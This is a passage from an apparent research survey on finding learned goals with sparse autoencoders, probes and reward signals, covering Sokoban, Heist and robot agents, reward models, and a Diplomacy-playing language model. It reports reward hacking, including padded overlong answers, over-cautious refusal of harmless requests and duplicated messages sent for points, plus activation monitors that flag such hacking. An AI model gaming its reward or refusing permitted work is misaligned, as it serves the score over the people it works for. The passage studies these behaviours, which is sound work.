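In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 levels, each a 10 × 10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The network has three recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, each holding one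 number for every square of the grid.

They treated the 32 numbers at each square as one activation and trained TopK dictionaries on them with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 features. They kept dictionaries that explained more than 90% of the variance and had features that looked interpretable. In the last layer they found features for targets, for boxes and targets not yet matched, for solved targets, and for the agent's next move in each direction. The target feature was active one square away from the real target. They allowed for such shifts when scoring features; otherwise, an almost perfect feature would have looked useless.

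The network's own channels were scored the same way. The target feature had an F1 of 98.0%, against 97.8% for the best single channel. The next-move features scored 5.9 points lower than single channels on average, and the feature for moving left scored 76.2% against 85.1%. Every interpretable feature in the dictionary corresponded to a channel that could have been read directly. An SAE helps when a network mixes several concepts in each channel, and this network had apparently kept them mostly separate.

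For causal tests, Taufeeque and colleagues used linear probes rather than SAE features. Given a probe with direction p, they raised its reading on an activation h to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

If the original reading was below α, the push raises it so that the dot product of h′ with p is exactly α. Otherwise the activation doesn't change, so the push is never larger than needed. The effect was measured by how often the agent's behaviour changed to match, both on average and in the best case. The best-case measure counts a trial as a success if the box could be sent in any of the three other directions without immediately getting stuck.

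| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave each square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave each square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for box directions reads out a plan, predicting at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing that plan often changed what the agent did. The probe for the next target sounds most like a goal, but it had the weakest effect. Ranking by F1 would also have put the next-box probe above the agent-direction probe, which had slightly more influence on behaviour.

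The researchers found a surprising habit, though not a goal. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Giving the network six extra steps of computation before it had to move removed about 75% of these early circles, so the agent was mostly using them to improve its plan. A probe for whether the agent was circling had an F1 of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for a probe that always answered yes. By the formula above, the 12.8% means that the agent was circling on about 7% of steps. The researchers concluded that the network probably doesn't represent that it is circling, in which case a feature search would have had little to find.

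Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the same network without SAEs or probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 that stored the planned paths of boxes or of the agent. Erasing these channels' memory of earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, versus 82.5% for the earlier probe. Editing the agent channels redirected it in 53.2% of cases, versus 20.7% for the probe.

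They also found a difference between the reward and what the network had learned. Training penalised every step, so a longer path should be worth less, but the values in the path channels didn't reflect path length. The agent usually took the shorter route because the network builds its plan a few squares at a time, and the shorter path connects to the target first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. They call the difference benign, and it has more to do with how the network chooses a route than with its goal. Of the game studies in this section, this one still came closest to finding an unexpected objective by looking inside a network, though it examined channels and weights rather than SAE features.

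### Dead features in a Q-network

A deep Q-network estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) trained SAEs on deep Q-networks that had learned a simple task. Some of the features were interpretable, but many were dead.

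DuPlessie noticed that the most effective Q-networks tended to produce SAEs with a consistent number of dead features. For a fixed dictionary size, the number of live features is then also consistent, and it might be roughly the number the task needs. This evidence comes from one toy problem and concerns how much a network represents, not its goals. A searcher could use the live feature count as a rough guide to dictionary size, since a simple game may need far fewer features than the dictionary has room for.

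### The Game of Hidden Rules

In the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent sorts coloured shapes into four buckets and learns only whether the game accepts each move. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules that never assign a shape to the same bucket. For example, circles go in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The game picks a rule at random for each episode and never reveals it. The sensible strategy is to try one rule and switch if the game rejects the first move. On a board of nine objects, this strategy averages half a mistake per episode, or 0.5/9 ≈ 5.6% of the objects.

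The trained agent, a small transformer, did roughly this with its weights frozen. Tan and colleagues then trained an SAE on the 256-number activations at the points where the agent chose an object or a bucket. It had more than 8,000 features, judging by their numbering. The SAE's training loss included an extra term that favored features that predicted the agent's action scores, so it's not surprising that some features represented actions.

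For each concept, such as "the agent chooses bucket 2", they selected all features whose precision was above a threshold and measured how often at least one was active when the concept was present (recall). At a threshold of 80%, recall was 78.5% for shapes and 100% for buckets. But the group was much less precise than its members, at 72.2% for shapes and 51.3% for buckets. This can happen when features are active on the same correct decisions but different wrong ones. For example, suppose ten features are all active on the same 8 decisions where the concept is present, and each is also active on 2 different decisions where it is absent. Each feature is 80% precise, but the group is active on 8 decisions with the concept and 20 without it, so its precision is 29%. The perfect recall for buckets is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The selection rule, as they define it, also doesn't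 require a minimum number of activations, so a feature that was active only once could count as perfectly precise.

Individual features are easier to interpret. One was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeded about half the time, as expected of a first guess between two rules. Another was active when the agent put squares in bucket 2, which was consistently correct because the agent did it only under the other rule. These features track steps in a strategy. The researchers had chosen the rules and predicted the strategy, so they learned nothing unexpected about the agent's aims, and they didn't steer or ablate any feature to see whether the agent relied on it.

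### Heist: one set of features for several targets

The maze agent with the cheese channels had only one object to find. Another group studied an agent with several targets in Heist, a maze game from the same collection as CoinRun. The player collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, and then takes a gem. To learn how the agent chose its target, the researchers watched its behavior, rather than searching its features, in a maze without locks where it could go straight to any object. It went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Training had always required the blue key first, and the agent had learned to follow that order out of habit, even when it no longer served any purpose.

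The same channels in the network were active whichever object came next, at different levels, rather than each target having its own channel. In one channel, strongly negative values covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and the channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. Adding a constant to every activation in one layer changed the agent's target, but the agent could still find its way around. An offset of +4.8 sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and an offset of −5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time, probably because a positive shift makes the activations look like those from later in the game.

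The researchers did use SAEs in this study. They trained five on each of two layers, with dictionaries four times as wide as the layer, and the agent played about as well on the reconstructions as on the original activations. They had hoped the SAEs would separate the targets into distinct features, but a single feature, like a single channel, could redirect the agent to different objects depending on its strength. Most of these interventions needed values outside the network's normal range. Setting activations to zero in chosen parts of the maze kept the agent out of those parts every time, and this is better evidence because zero is a normal value.

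A search that treats features as either on or off would probably fail here. If a feature is active whichever key comes next, its precision for "the blue key is next" is no higher than the fraction of the time that the blue key is next. But a linear probe on one layer identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy, so the network had the information. Someone who found no target feature in this dictionary might wrongly conclude that the agent did not represent its target internally.

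### Robot policies: ranking by key moments

The same problem arises at a larger scale in robots. Vision-language-action policies such as OpenVLA and π0.5 take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. In simulated tasks, the researcher still knows the robot's position and whether it succeeded, but a feature has no obvious label because the policy outputs movements rather than words.

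Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, 2026) trained BatchTopK dictionaries on activations from OpenVLA and π0.5 as the two policies performed tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation. The dictionaries had 32,768 features for OpenVLA, 2,048 for π0.5's image and language component, and 1,024 for its action expert, which produces movements.

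The researchers first checked whether the policies still worked on reconstructed activations. π0.5's success rate stayed above 95%, but OpenVLA's fell from 68.0% to zero with reconstructions at layer 16, even though the dictionary explained 99.9% of the variance there. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a fixed set of options, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one. Often the robot stopped moving, so the camera image stayed the same and the policy repeated its mistake. At layer 31, the closest to the output, success was 34.8%, so the researchers used that layer for their search.

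To find events, they reduced each run to the few points needed to redraw the path of the robot's hand, about four to seven per run. They grouped similar points within a task into events such as grasping or releasing and ranked the features in four ways:

- by how sharply a feature changes around an event, in the shape of a spike, a step up or a step down;
- by its average strength around events;
- by its average strength over the whole task;
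- at random, among features that are active at least once.

Ranking features by average strength can give different results from ranking them by change. Suppose one feature has a strength of 10 throughout the window around an event, and another goes 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2. Their average strengths are 10 and 1, so ranking by strength puts the first feature higher. Ranking by change subtracts each feature's average before looking for a shape. The first feature becomes zero everywhere and the second becomes −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, a clear step up, so the second ranks higher. On OpenVLA, the top features by change and by average strength around events overlapped by only 5%.

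Jin and colleagues then set one top-ranked feature at a time to zero while the robot worked. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points, and the rows for π0.5 give the range over four layers.

| Policy | Change at events | Strength at events | Strength over task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5, image and language | −0.7 to −2.7 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
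| π0.5, action expert | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

On OpenVLA, ranking by change clearly found more important features than ranking by strength. In π0.5, the choice of ranking made little difference, because ablating one feature did almost nothing in the image and language part, and ablating any highly ranked feature in the action expert ruined nearly everything. A feature whose loss breaks the whole policy could be part of a goal, but it could equally be part of the general ability to move an arm. Ablating event features hurt other tasks about as much as the tasks they came from, in both OpenVLA and the action expert, which supports the second reading.

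Scaling features by milder amounts changed how the robot moved. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 made π0.5 lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher, and it still succeeded in all 20 trials. A second feature, picked at random, raised the lift by 6.1 cm in another task, so a useful feature doesn't have to rank highly. In the test closest to a goal, the researchers told a real robot to approach either red or yellow packets of chips. Suppressing selected features in the action expert's last layer left the hand farther from the requested packets. The effect depended on the layer and the strength, and the researchers don't claim they can choose which packet the robot approaches.

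They found event detectors and movement controls, but no aim that they hadn't given the robot. Their method would have trouble finding one because it builds events only from the path of the robot's hand. As they point out, it would miss a switch in which object the robot is handling if the path stayed the same. A change of target might look like such a switch.

### Naming robot features by rule

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used precision and recall more strictly. Before looking at any activations, they listed concepts that described either the state, such as "bowl grasped", or a decision, such as "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept only if its precision and recall were both above fixed minimums and the feature had been active often enough. If several concepts qualified, they chose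 the one with the highest recall. They kept the name only if it still met the same minimums in new episodes, spread over several runs.

They also tried several thresholds for counting a feature as active and included the threshold in the name. Weak activity tends to be scattered over many kinds of scene, while strong activity is more specific, so a feature can match "bowl grasped" poorly at a low threshold and well at a high one. Setting a threshold would help with the platform feature in CoinRun, but less with the Heist agent, where both low and high values had a meaning.

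Ahmed and colleagues' results bear on a dispute about whether robot features generalise. Swann and colleagues had found that at most one feature in ten was general, and fewer than one in 200 for OpenVLA, with the rest tied to a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging all of a frame's activations into one before training the SAE. They encoded each position separately, which keeps the planned action apart from the image. In OpenVLA, they then held single named features at a high value while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–25% to 92–100%, whereas random features of the same size didn't steer the arm. This is strong evidence that the policy uses these features, though only for simple movements.

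A failure detector built from the named features separated π0.5's failing runs from its successful ones with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 using the full activations, and raised half as many false alarms. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because each feature has a name, the detector can also indicate why a run failed. If "gripper closing next" is active and "gripper near the bowl" is not, it attributes the failure to the policy's decision to close the gripper too early, where an observer would see only a missed bowl. The method can't identify a goal that nobody wrote down, because it only assigns names from an existing list.

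### Features of success and failure

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, ranked features by how runs ended, which requires no list of concepts. OpenVLA succeeded in 51.6% of 500 runs on ten tasks. They trained a TopK dictionary of 2,048 features on the model's first layer. They scored each feature on each run by its highest average strength over any 40 consecutive steps, then measured how often the robot had succeeded in the feature's 30 highest-scoring runs.

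For feature 480, the robot had failed in 29 of the 30 attempts, across four tasks, and for feature 1578 it had succeeded in 28 of 30. Feature 480 was strong when the robot had almost stopped moving near the object it was supposed to pick up. A vision-language model then described clips from the moments when a feature rose, and the researchers tested these descriptions on new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, against 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions. The description of feature 850 did worse than guessing, at 0.42.

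Ranking by outcome can confuse failure with task difficulty. The robot succeeded only 12% of the time at putting two moka pots on a stove, so a feature that only detected that task would have had about 26 failures in its top 30 runs. This is a concern for features 467 and 850, whose descriptions both involve that task, but less so for feature 480, which covers four tasks.

Rogers and colleagues also tested whether the warning came early enough to be useful. They restored saved simulator states and ran the policy several times from each one to find the point after which it almost never recovered. Before that point, the SAE features predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.71 and the original activations with 0.65, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. One alarm setting caught 88% of failures in time but also went off in 64% of successful runs. A stricter setting went off in 14% of successful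 runs and caught 33% of failures in time.

These are signs of failure, and the researchers didn't steer or ablate any of the features, so the stalling may or may not depend on feature 480. The search also found no alternative goal. A robot that stops beside a moka pot has failed at its task, but nothing in the feature's activity suggests that it was pursuing something else. Ranking features by outcome could in principle expose a competing goal, because a policy that reliably did the wrong thing would have features that were strong in its failed runs. But the researcher would still have to distinguish such a feature from one for being stuck, and when robots fail about half the time, most of the top-ranked features are likely to be for being stuck.

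## Features tied to reward in language models

No simulator records the true state of a conversation, so language model researchers can't check a feature against facts such as where a coin is. Instead, they can use the reward that a model receives for each answer during reinforcement learning. Some researchers split the reward into features, others use it to sort answers, and others track features as training raises it.

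### Splitting a reward model's score

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. The reward model is usually a language model too, except that its last step turns an activation h into a single number:

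R = w·h + b

This step is linear, so any way of splitting h into a sum also splits the score. An SAE rebuilds h as a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength fᵢ, which gives

R ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + c, where ωᵢ = w·dᵢ

Suppose w = (2, −1) and two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their weights are their dot products with w, which are 2 and 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If an answer activates them at strengths 3 and 5, the first adds 6 points to the score and the second adds 2, although the second is more active. Weight times strength is exactly what a feature adds to the reconstructed score, so it is a natural way to rank features.

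Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the SAE into the reward model. They trained a TopK dictionary on the middle layer of Llama 3 models, using only the last token of each sentence to get features for whole sentences rather than single words. They then removed the layers above that one, froze the encoder, and trained the lower layers and one weight per feature on about 80,000 preference comparisons. The reward score is the sum of each feature's activation times its weight, and it has no reconstruction error because it doesn't use the decoder.

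GPT-4o described the features based on the texts that activated them. A feature for calculations and programming had a positive weight, and one for harmful or illegal advice had a negative weight. Some descriptions fit the texts only loosely. The examples for "ethical considerations" include a stock closing line that invites further questions, and those for a "derogatory and offensive" feature include a mild joke about a bar.

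To test whether the features controlled the score, Zhang and colleagues found the feature that differed most between preferred and rejected answers on a safety dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores on safety data rose, while scores on unrelated data barely changed. The rise follows from the formula, since a larger weight changes the score wherever the feature is active. The small change on unrelated data is more informative, because it means the feature was mostly inactive outside its topic.

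The reward model also scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test, slightly above GPT-4.1's 72.3, so making its reward scores readable didn't reduce accuracy. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the benchmark score to 68.4.

A reward model's features represent what training rewards. The trained model may learn to pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did, so a search for the learned goal has to start from the trained model's own behaviour or activations.

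### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from behaviour. They assume access only to the answers of a model before and after RLHF, and ask which reward would explain the change. Their assumption is that training makes an answer more likely in proportion to the exponential of its reward:

P_after(answer) = P_before(answer) × exp(R/β) / Z

Here β controls how closely the trained model stays to the original, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer. They avoid it by giving a new network one answer from the trained model and four from the original model, all to the same prompt, and training it to pick out the first. The chance it assigns to answer i is

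exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(R₀) + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R₄))

and Z cancels. If the network scores the trained model's answer at 2 and the other four at 0, it assigns the right answer a chance of 7.39/11.39, or 65%. Training pushes this up, and the network's scores become the reconstructed reward.

The method was tested on models trained with five known reward models. The reconstructed and true rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 and ranked pairs of answers the same way in 84–88% of cases. GPT-4 preferred the answers of new models trained on the reconstructed reward to those of the original RLHF models 46–49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good.

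The reconstruction still depends on which prompts the researchers sample. If every prompt resembles CoinRun's training levels, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for running right explain the answers equally well.

Beigi and colleagues then trained a TopK dictionary on the last activation of the reconstructed reward network. They added a term to the SAE's loss that penalises errors along w, the direction that determines the score:

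L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(w·h − w·ĥ)²

This encourages the dictionary to keep features that matter for the reward, even if they account for little of the activation.

The aim was to find features behind reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. They took a set of hacked answers, averaged each feature's contribution ωᵢfᵢ over them, and compared this average H̄ᵢ with the feature's mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ over ordinary answers:

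Hᵢ = (H̄ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Suppose a helpfulness feature adds 1.0 point on hacked answers and normally adds 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its index is (1.0 − 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.2. A padding feature that adds 0.4 on hacked answers and normally adds 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has an index of (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 3. The padding feature's contribution is more unusual, even though the helpfulness feature adds more to the score. The flagged features were those with a positive average contribution on hacked answers and an index above 2.

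The 22 features flagged for a model that had learned to write overlong answers fell into four families: verbose elaboration (8), restating points already made (6), unnecessary caveats (5) and list-like padding (3). The 19 flagged for a model that had become too cautious fell into three: stock refusals (7), hedging and deference (7) and phrases that invoke safety (5). GPT-4o named each feature based on the 100 passages in the hacked set that activated it most. These names could mislead, like the CoinRun label for buzzsaws, which matched the feature's strongest examples but not its activity elsewhere.

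The researchers checked the features in several ways, including a permutation test. They drew about 1,000 random sets of ordinary answers, each as large as the hacked set, and recalculated the index for each to see how often chance alone produced a value as high. The flagged features passed after a correction for testing many features at once. This rules out sampling noise, but the hacked answers may still differ from ordinary ones in some other way, such as topic.

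A prompt's topic could matter because the method can't determine the reward's absolute level. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change which one the network chooses, so a feature that describes only the prompt can have almost any weight. If many of the hacked answers responded to medical questions, a feature for medical questions might have a high index without affecting which answer the reward favours.

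The summed contributions of the flagged features also separated hacked from normal answers, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 on three kinds of hacking. The original reward scored 0.68 to 0.72, and simple rules such as measuring length scored 0.58 to 0.79.

The most demanding check was to retrain the model on a reward that penalised the flagged features. The over-cautious model's refusal rate fell from 23.4% to 8.2% on harmless requests and rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%, on harmful ones. This method did better than five other ways of limiting reward hacking, but it wasn't compared with penalising an equal number of randomly chosen features, which would show how much the choice of features mattered.

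Beigi and colleagues' method finds individual features without being told what to look for, but it needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hacking in question. As they acknowledge, collecting these examples requires some idea of what the hacking looks like, which makes the method less useful for behaviour nobody has anticipated. The features also belong to the reconstructed reward network, so a convincing result would describe what the language model's behaviour tends towards but wouldn't locate that objective inside the language model.

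### Sorting answers by reward

Using the reward only as a label takes less work. In GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, a model produces several answers to the same prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Researchers can sort the answers by score, train a dictionary on the model's activations and look for features that differ between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

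In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) used reward to select the training data for a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They started with a public collection of GRPO answers whose rewards ranged from −1 to 3. They called answers with a reward of at least 2 "good reasoning" and those with at most 0.5 "bad reasoning". After removing non-English and incoherent text, they kept 1,000 of each. They then trained a JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 features on the activations of layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. The SAE's loss did not include the reward.

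They measured how well the features separated the classes with the silhouette score. For each answer, a is its average distance to its own class and b is its average distance to the other class:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the classes form tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means they overlap. An answer with a = 1 and b = 5 scores 0.8.

Across all 16,384 features, the classes overlapped almost completely, scoring 0.005. Nagilla and colleagues then kept only the features that individually separated the classes and used them to map the answers into a low-dimensional space, which raised the score to 0.79. But they selected the features and measured the separation on the same answers.

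Nagilla and colleagues also ran the same answers through a generic dictionary trained on ordinary text. None of its features passed the selection threshold, so they took the 50 that differed most between the classes. These scored 0.02, compared with 0.79 for the selected features of the reward-informed dictionary. With all features, the generic dictionary scored 0.012, slightly above the reward-informed dictionary's 0.005. They conclude that the 0.79 reflects a dictionary fitted to this particular dataset.

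To find out what the separation was based on, they then trained a simple classifier on only words and short phrases, with no access to activations. It separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out answers. Using just an answer's length, whether it closed its reasoning section, and whether it put a final answer in a box gave an AUROC of 0.70. Among good answers, 99% had a boxed answer and all closed the reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of bad ones. The median good answer had 1,211 words and the median bad one 453.

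Much of what looked like good reasoning was therefore completeness. An answer that stops early can't earn the reward for a correct result, and its text also looks different. Nagilla and colleagues attribute most of the separation to completeness, though their figures are a little less decisive. The three cues account for 0.20 of the 0.33 by which the word classifier beats chance, with a wide margin of error. The word classifier also barely got worse when they removed digits and formatting cues. The remaining signal could come from reasoning quality, topic or vocabulary.

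Task difficulty caused a similar problem when researchers ranked robot features by success. In this study, a feature for writing a final answer could look like a feature for reasoning well. Two of the separating features were readable, one for mathematical symbols and one for words such as "formula" and "remember", but the researchers didn't steer or ablate either one. They also didn't train a dictionary on unsorted answers from the same source, so it isn't clear whether sorting by reward helped.

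### Monitoring for reward hacking

A researcher can also train one model to exploit its grader and another to behave normally, then compare their activations, instead of sorting answers by reward. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used this approach to build a monitor for reward hacking in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned three language models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, on mixtures of ordinary instructions and reward-hacking examples. The share of hacking examples ranged from 0% to 100%.

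They trained SAEs on the last four layers, using activations from only the two extreme versions. At each layer, a simple classifier used a compressed form of the features to estimate the probability that a token came from the hacking version. The monitor averaged these probabilities over tokens and then over layers, and flagged an answer if the final average was at least 0.5.

The monitor's average estimate mostly rose with the share of hacking data across the intermediate mixtures, which the monitor hadn't seen. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was actually a hack, and the monitor's F1 against those judgments ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 for the mixtures. For comparison, a monitor that always raised an alarm would have an F1 of 0.89 if 80% of a model's answers were hacks.

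The classifier also learned to tell two fine-tuned models apart, which isn't quite the same as recognising hacking, because the two sets of training examples may have differed in style or subject as well as honesty. Wilhelm and colleagues don't compare the monitor with a probe trained directly on the activations, though Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest such a probe could do as well. And because the classifier works on compressed mixtures of features, it can flag possible hacking but doesn't identify a feature that a researcher could steer or ablate.

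The timing of the signal helps in choosing which tokens to search. When the models reasoned step by step, the monitor's estimate started high and fell in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. A search that reads only an answer's last token could miss a pattern like Llama's.

### Following features through a training run

Features can be ranked by how closely their activity follows the reward during training. A feature that becomes stronger as the reward rises may reflect something that training has taught the model. This method is related to model comparison, which ranks features by how their activity differs between two versions of a model, but it uses every training step between them.

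Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray one another while competing for territory. They used GRPO to train the language model Qwen3-235B to play it. The agent earned 1 point for gaining each supply centre (a territory that counts towards winning), a smaller bonus for being ahead of its starting position, and 0.02 points for each message sent in movement phases. Only one of their two 25-step training runs improved, and they mainly analysed 900 games from that run.

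Yan and colleagues ran the agent's transcripts through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and used a public dictionary of about 262,000 features for that model. The features therefore label what the agent wrote, and a goal that left no trace in the text wouldn't appear among them.

The search covered only the agent's own output, including its private reasoning. Each feature's activity in a game was reduced to one number, such as its total or maximum strength, and that number was tracked across training steps. One measure of the trend was the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, so a feature that rises at every step scores 1 even if the rises are uneven. About 60% of features had a positive correlation, so a rise alone is weak evidence that a feature is tied to reward. Longer transcripts, for example, would raise the totals of many features at once.

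A language model then described each high-ranking feature and rated how interesting it was for understanding the agent. Features rated below 3 out of 5 were dropped, and a language model grouped the rest into "Meta-Features", each with a hypothesis about training. One group combined four features related to Napoleon, empire and royal titles, with the hypothesis that the agent increasingly adopts an imperial persona. Two of those features rose sharply at step 13.

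For comparison, the researchers also generated hypotheses without an SAE. One language model summarised each game, then summarised the summaries for each training step, and another proposed hypotheses from those summaries.

The SAE picked up small habits of language that the summarizer mostly missed, such as imperial role-play, formal treaty proposals, switching into foreign languages, and the agent correcting itself partway through its reasoning. The summarizer found patterns that develop over a whole game, such as a growing focus on attacking Germany, proposing peace just before an attack, and avoiding early elimination. Yan and colleagues attribute this difference to the summaries covering whole games while the features respond to short stretches of the agent's own text. The findings partly overlap, since both methods found that tool errors decreased, and the summarizer's hypothesis about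 diplomatic aggression mentions ultimatums, which Yan and colleagues list among the SAE's discoveries.

To evaluate the hypotheses, three developers of the training environment rated whether each one was helpful and easy to apply. Three language models and 32 people also saw one excerpt from early in training and one from late, and guessed which came later, with and without the hypothesis as a hint.

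| Source of hypotheses | Experts: helpful | Experts: interpretable | Significantly helped language models | Improved people's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Single SAE features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 | not tested |
| Grouped SAE features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |

The experts liked the summarizer's hypotheses best, but those hypotheses worked worst as hints. Grouping features gave better results than using single features on every measure where the two were compared.

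The test with language models was easier than it looks because of how the researchers chose the excerpts. For the hypothesis that imperial role-play increases, they paired a late excerpt where the relevant features were active with a random early one. A judge who was given this hypothesis as a hint and believed it would usually be right even if role-play hadn't increased. The average gain was about the same, 7 to 8 percentage points, when both excerpts were random, so this choice probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But that average is far below the best hypothesis's 53-point gain.

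People guessed correctly 48% of the time without a hint, which is no better than chance. The hint about the agent dividing the map into "my" and "your" territory raised this to 100%, and the one about imperial role-play raised it to 83%. Other hints lowered accuracy. It fell to 20% with the hint about foreign languages, partly because several excerpts contained no foreign language, and to zero with the summarizer's hint about tool errors. The study had 277 responses for 18 hypotheses, or about 15 each, so the individual figures are very uncertain. Still, experts had found many of these hypotheses helpful, and the result suggests that a plausible description of a feature can mislead the person using it.

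Yan and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours they found improved play. They described ten of them, with examples, in the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 agent playing France. Its average score was 43.65, which was 14.2% higher than the 38.20 it averaged with standard instructions. The evidence for this gain is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests. They report playing ten games with each set of instructions, but their test statistic of 2.91 matches 20 games each. With ten, it would be 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

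It is also hard to credit the gain to the SAE alone. Two of the ten behaviours, the focus on Germany and bold opening moves, match hypotheses from the summarizer. There was no comparison with ordinary strategy advice, which might have helped as much.

The features also helped the researchers compare their two training runs. From step 6 onward, a classifier using 20 features could distinguish games from the two runs with an AUROC of at least 0.8, although the rewards didn't diverge until step 9. Most of the signal came from one feature, which was active when the agent correctly used the tool for ending a phase of the game, something only the successful run learned to do.

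One feature tracked the agent sending duplicate messages, a form of reward hacking, since each message earned 0.02 points. While investigating it, Yan and colleagues noticed that the agent had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A second feature tracked these entries and rose together with the first. A simple text search for the repeated entries confirmed both patterns. They suggest that a habit learned for reward had spread to a similar action that wasn't rewarded, though it is unclear whether this counts as an unforeseen objective. They didn't test the cause, for example by removing the reward for messages and training again.

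### Reward signals in a model's own activations

The Diplomacy features came from a model reading someone else's transcripts. In Llama 3 70B, Demircan and colleagues looked for reward quantities in the activations of the model that was making the choices. They compared its features with the temporal-difference error from Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value Q of taking action a in state s:

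δ = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ discounts future rewards and α is the learning rate. Suppose an action has an estimated value of 2 and earns no immediate reward, but leads to a state where the best action is worth 5. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so the action was better than expected. With α = 0.5, its estimated value rises to 3.25.

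In the main test, Llama chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again and received a reward. It was instructed to maximise reward, and it learned from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. Q-learning predicted its choices better than a version based only on immediate reward, and much better than a rule that repeated past choices.

Demircan and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of Llama's 80 layers, using activations from this game and two variants in which the rewards or the effects of actions changed partway through. A feature in layer 34 matched the temporal-difference error best, with a correlation of 0.58. Its activation jumped when Llama received an unexpected reward or entered an unexpected state. Setting this feature to zero made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learner, while ablating the unrelated control feature didn't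 make its play less like Q-learning.

The researchers found similar features when Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent in a 5 × 5 grid. Ablating four features with correlations of at least 0.75 made its predictions much worse, while ablating control features from the same layers had little effect. Replacing the rewards in the prompt with random ones also made the predictions less accurate, so Llama was using the rewards and not just copying patterns of movement.

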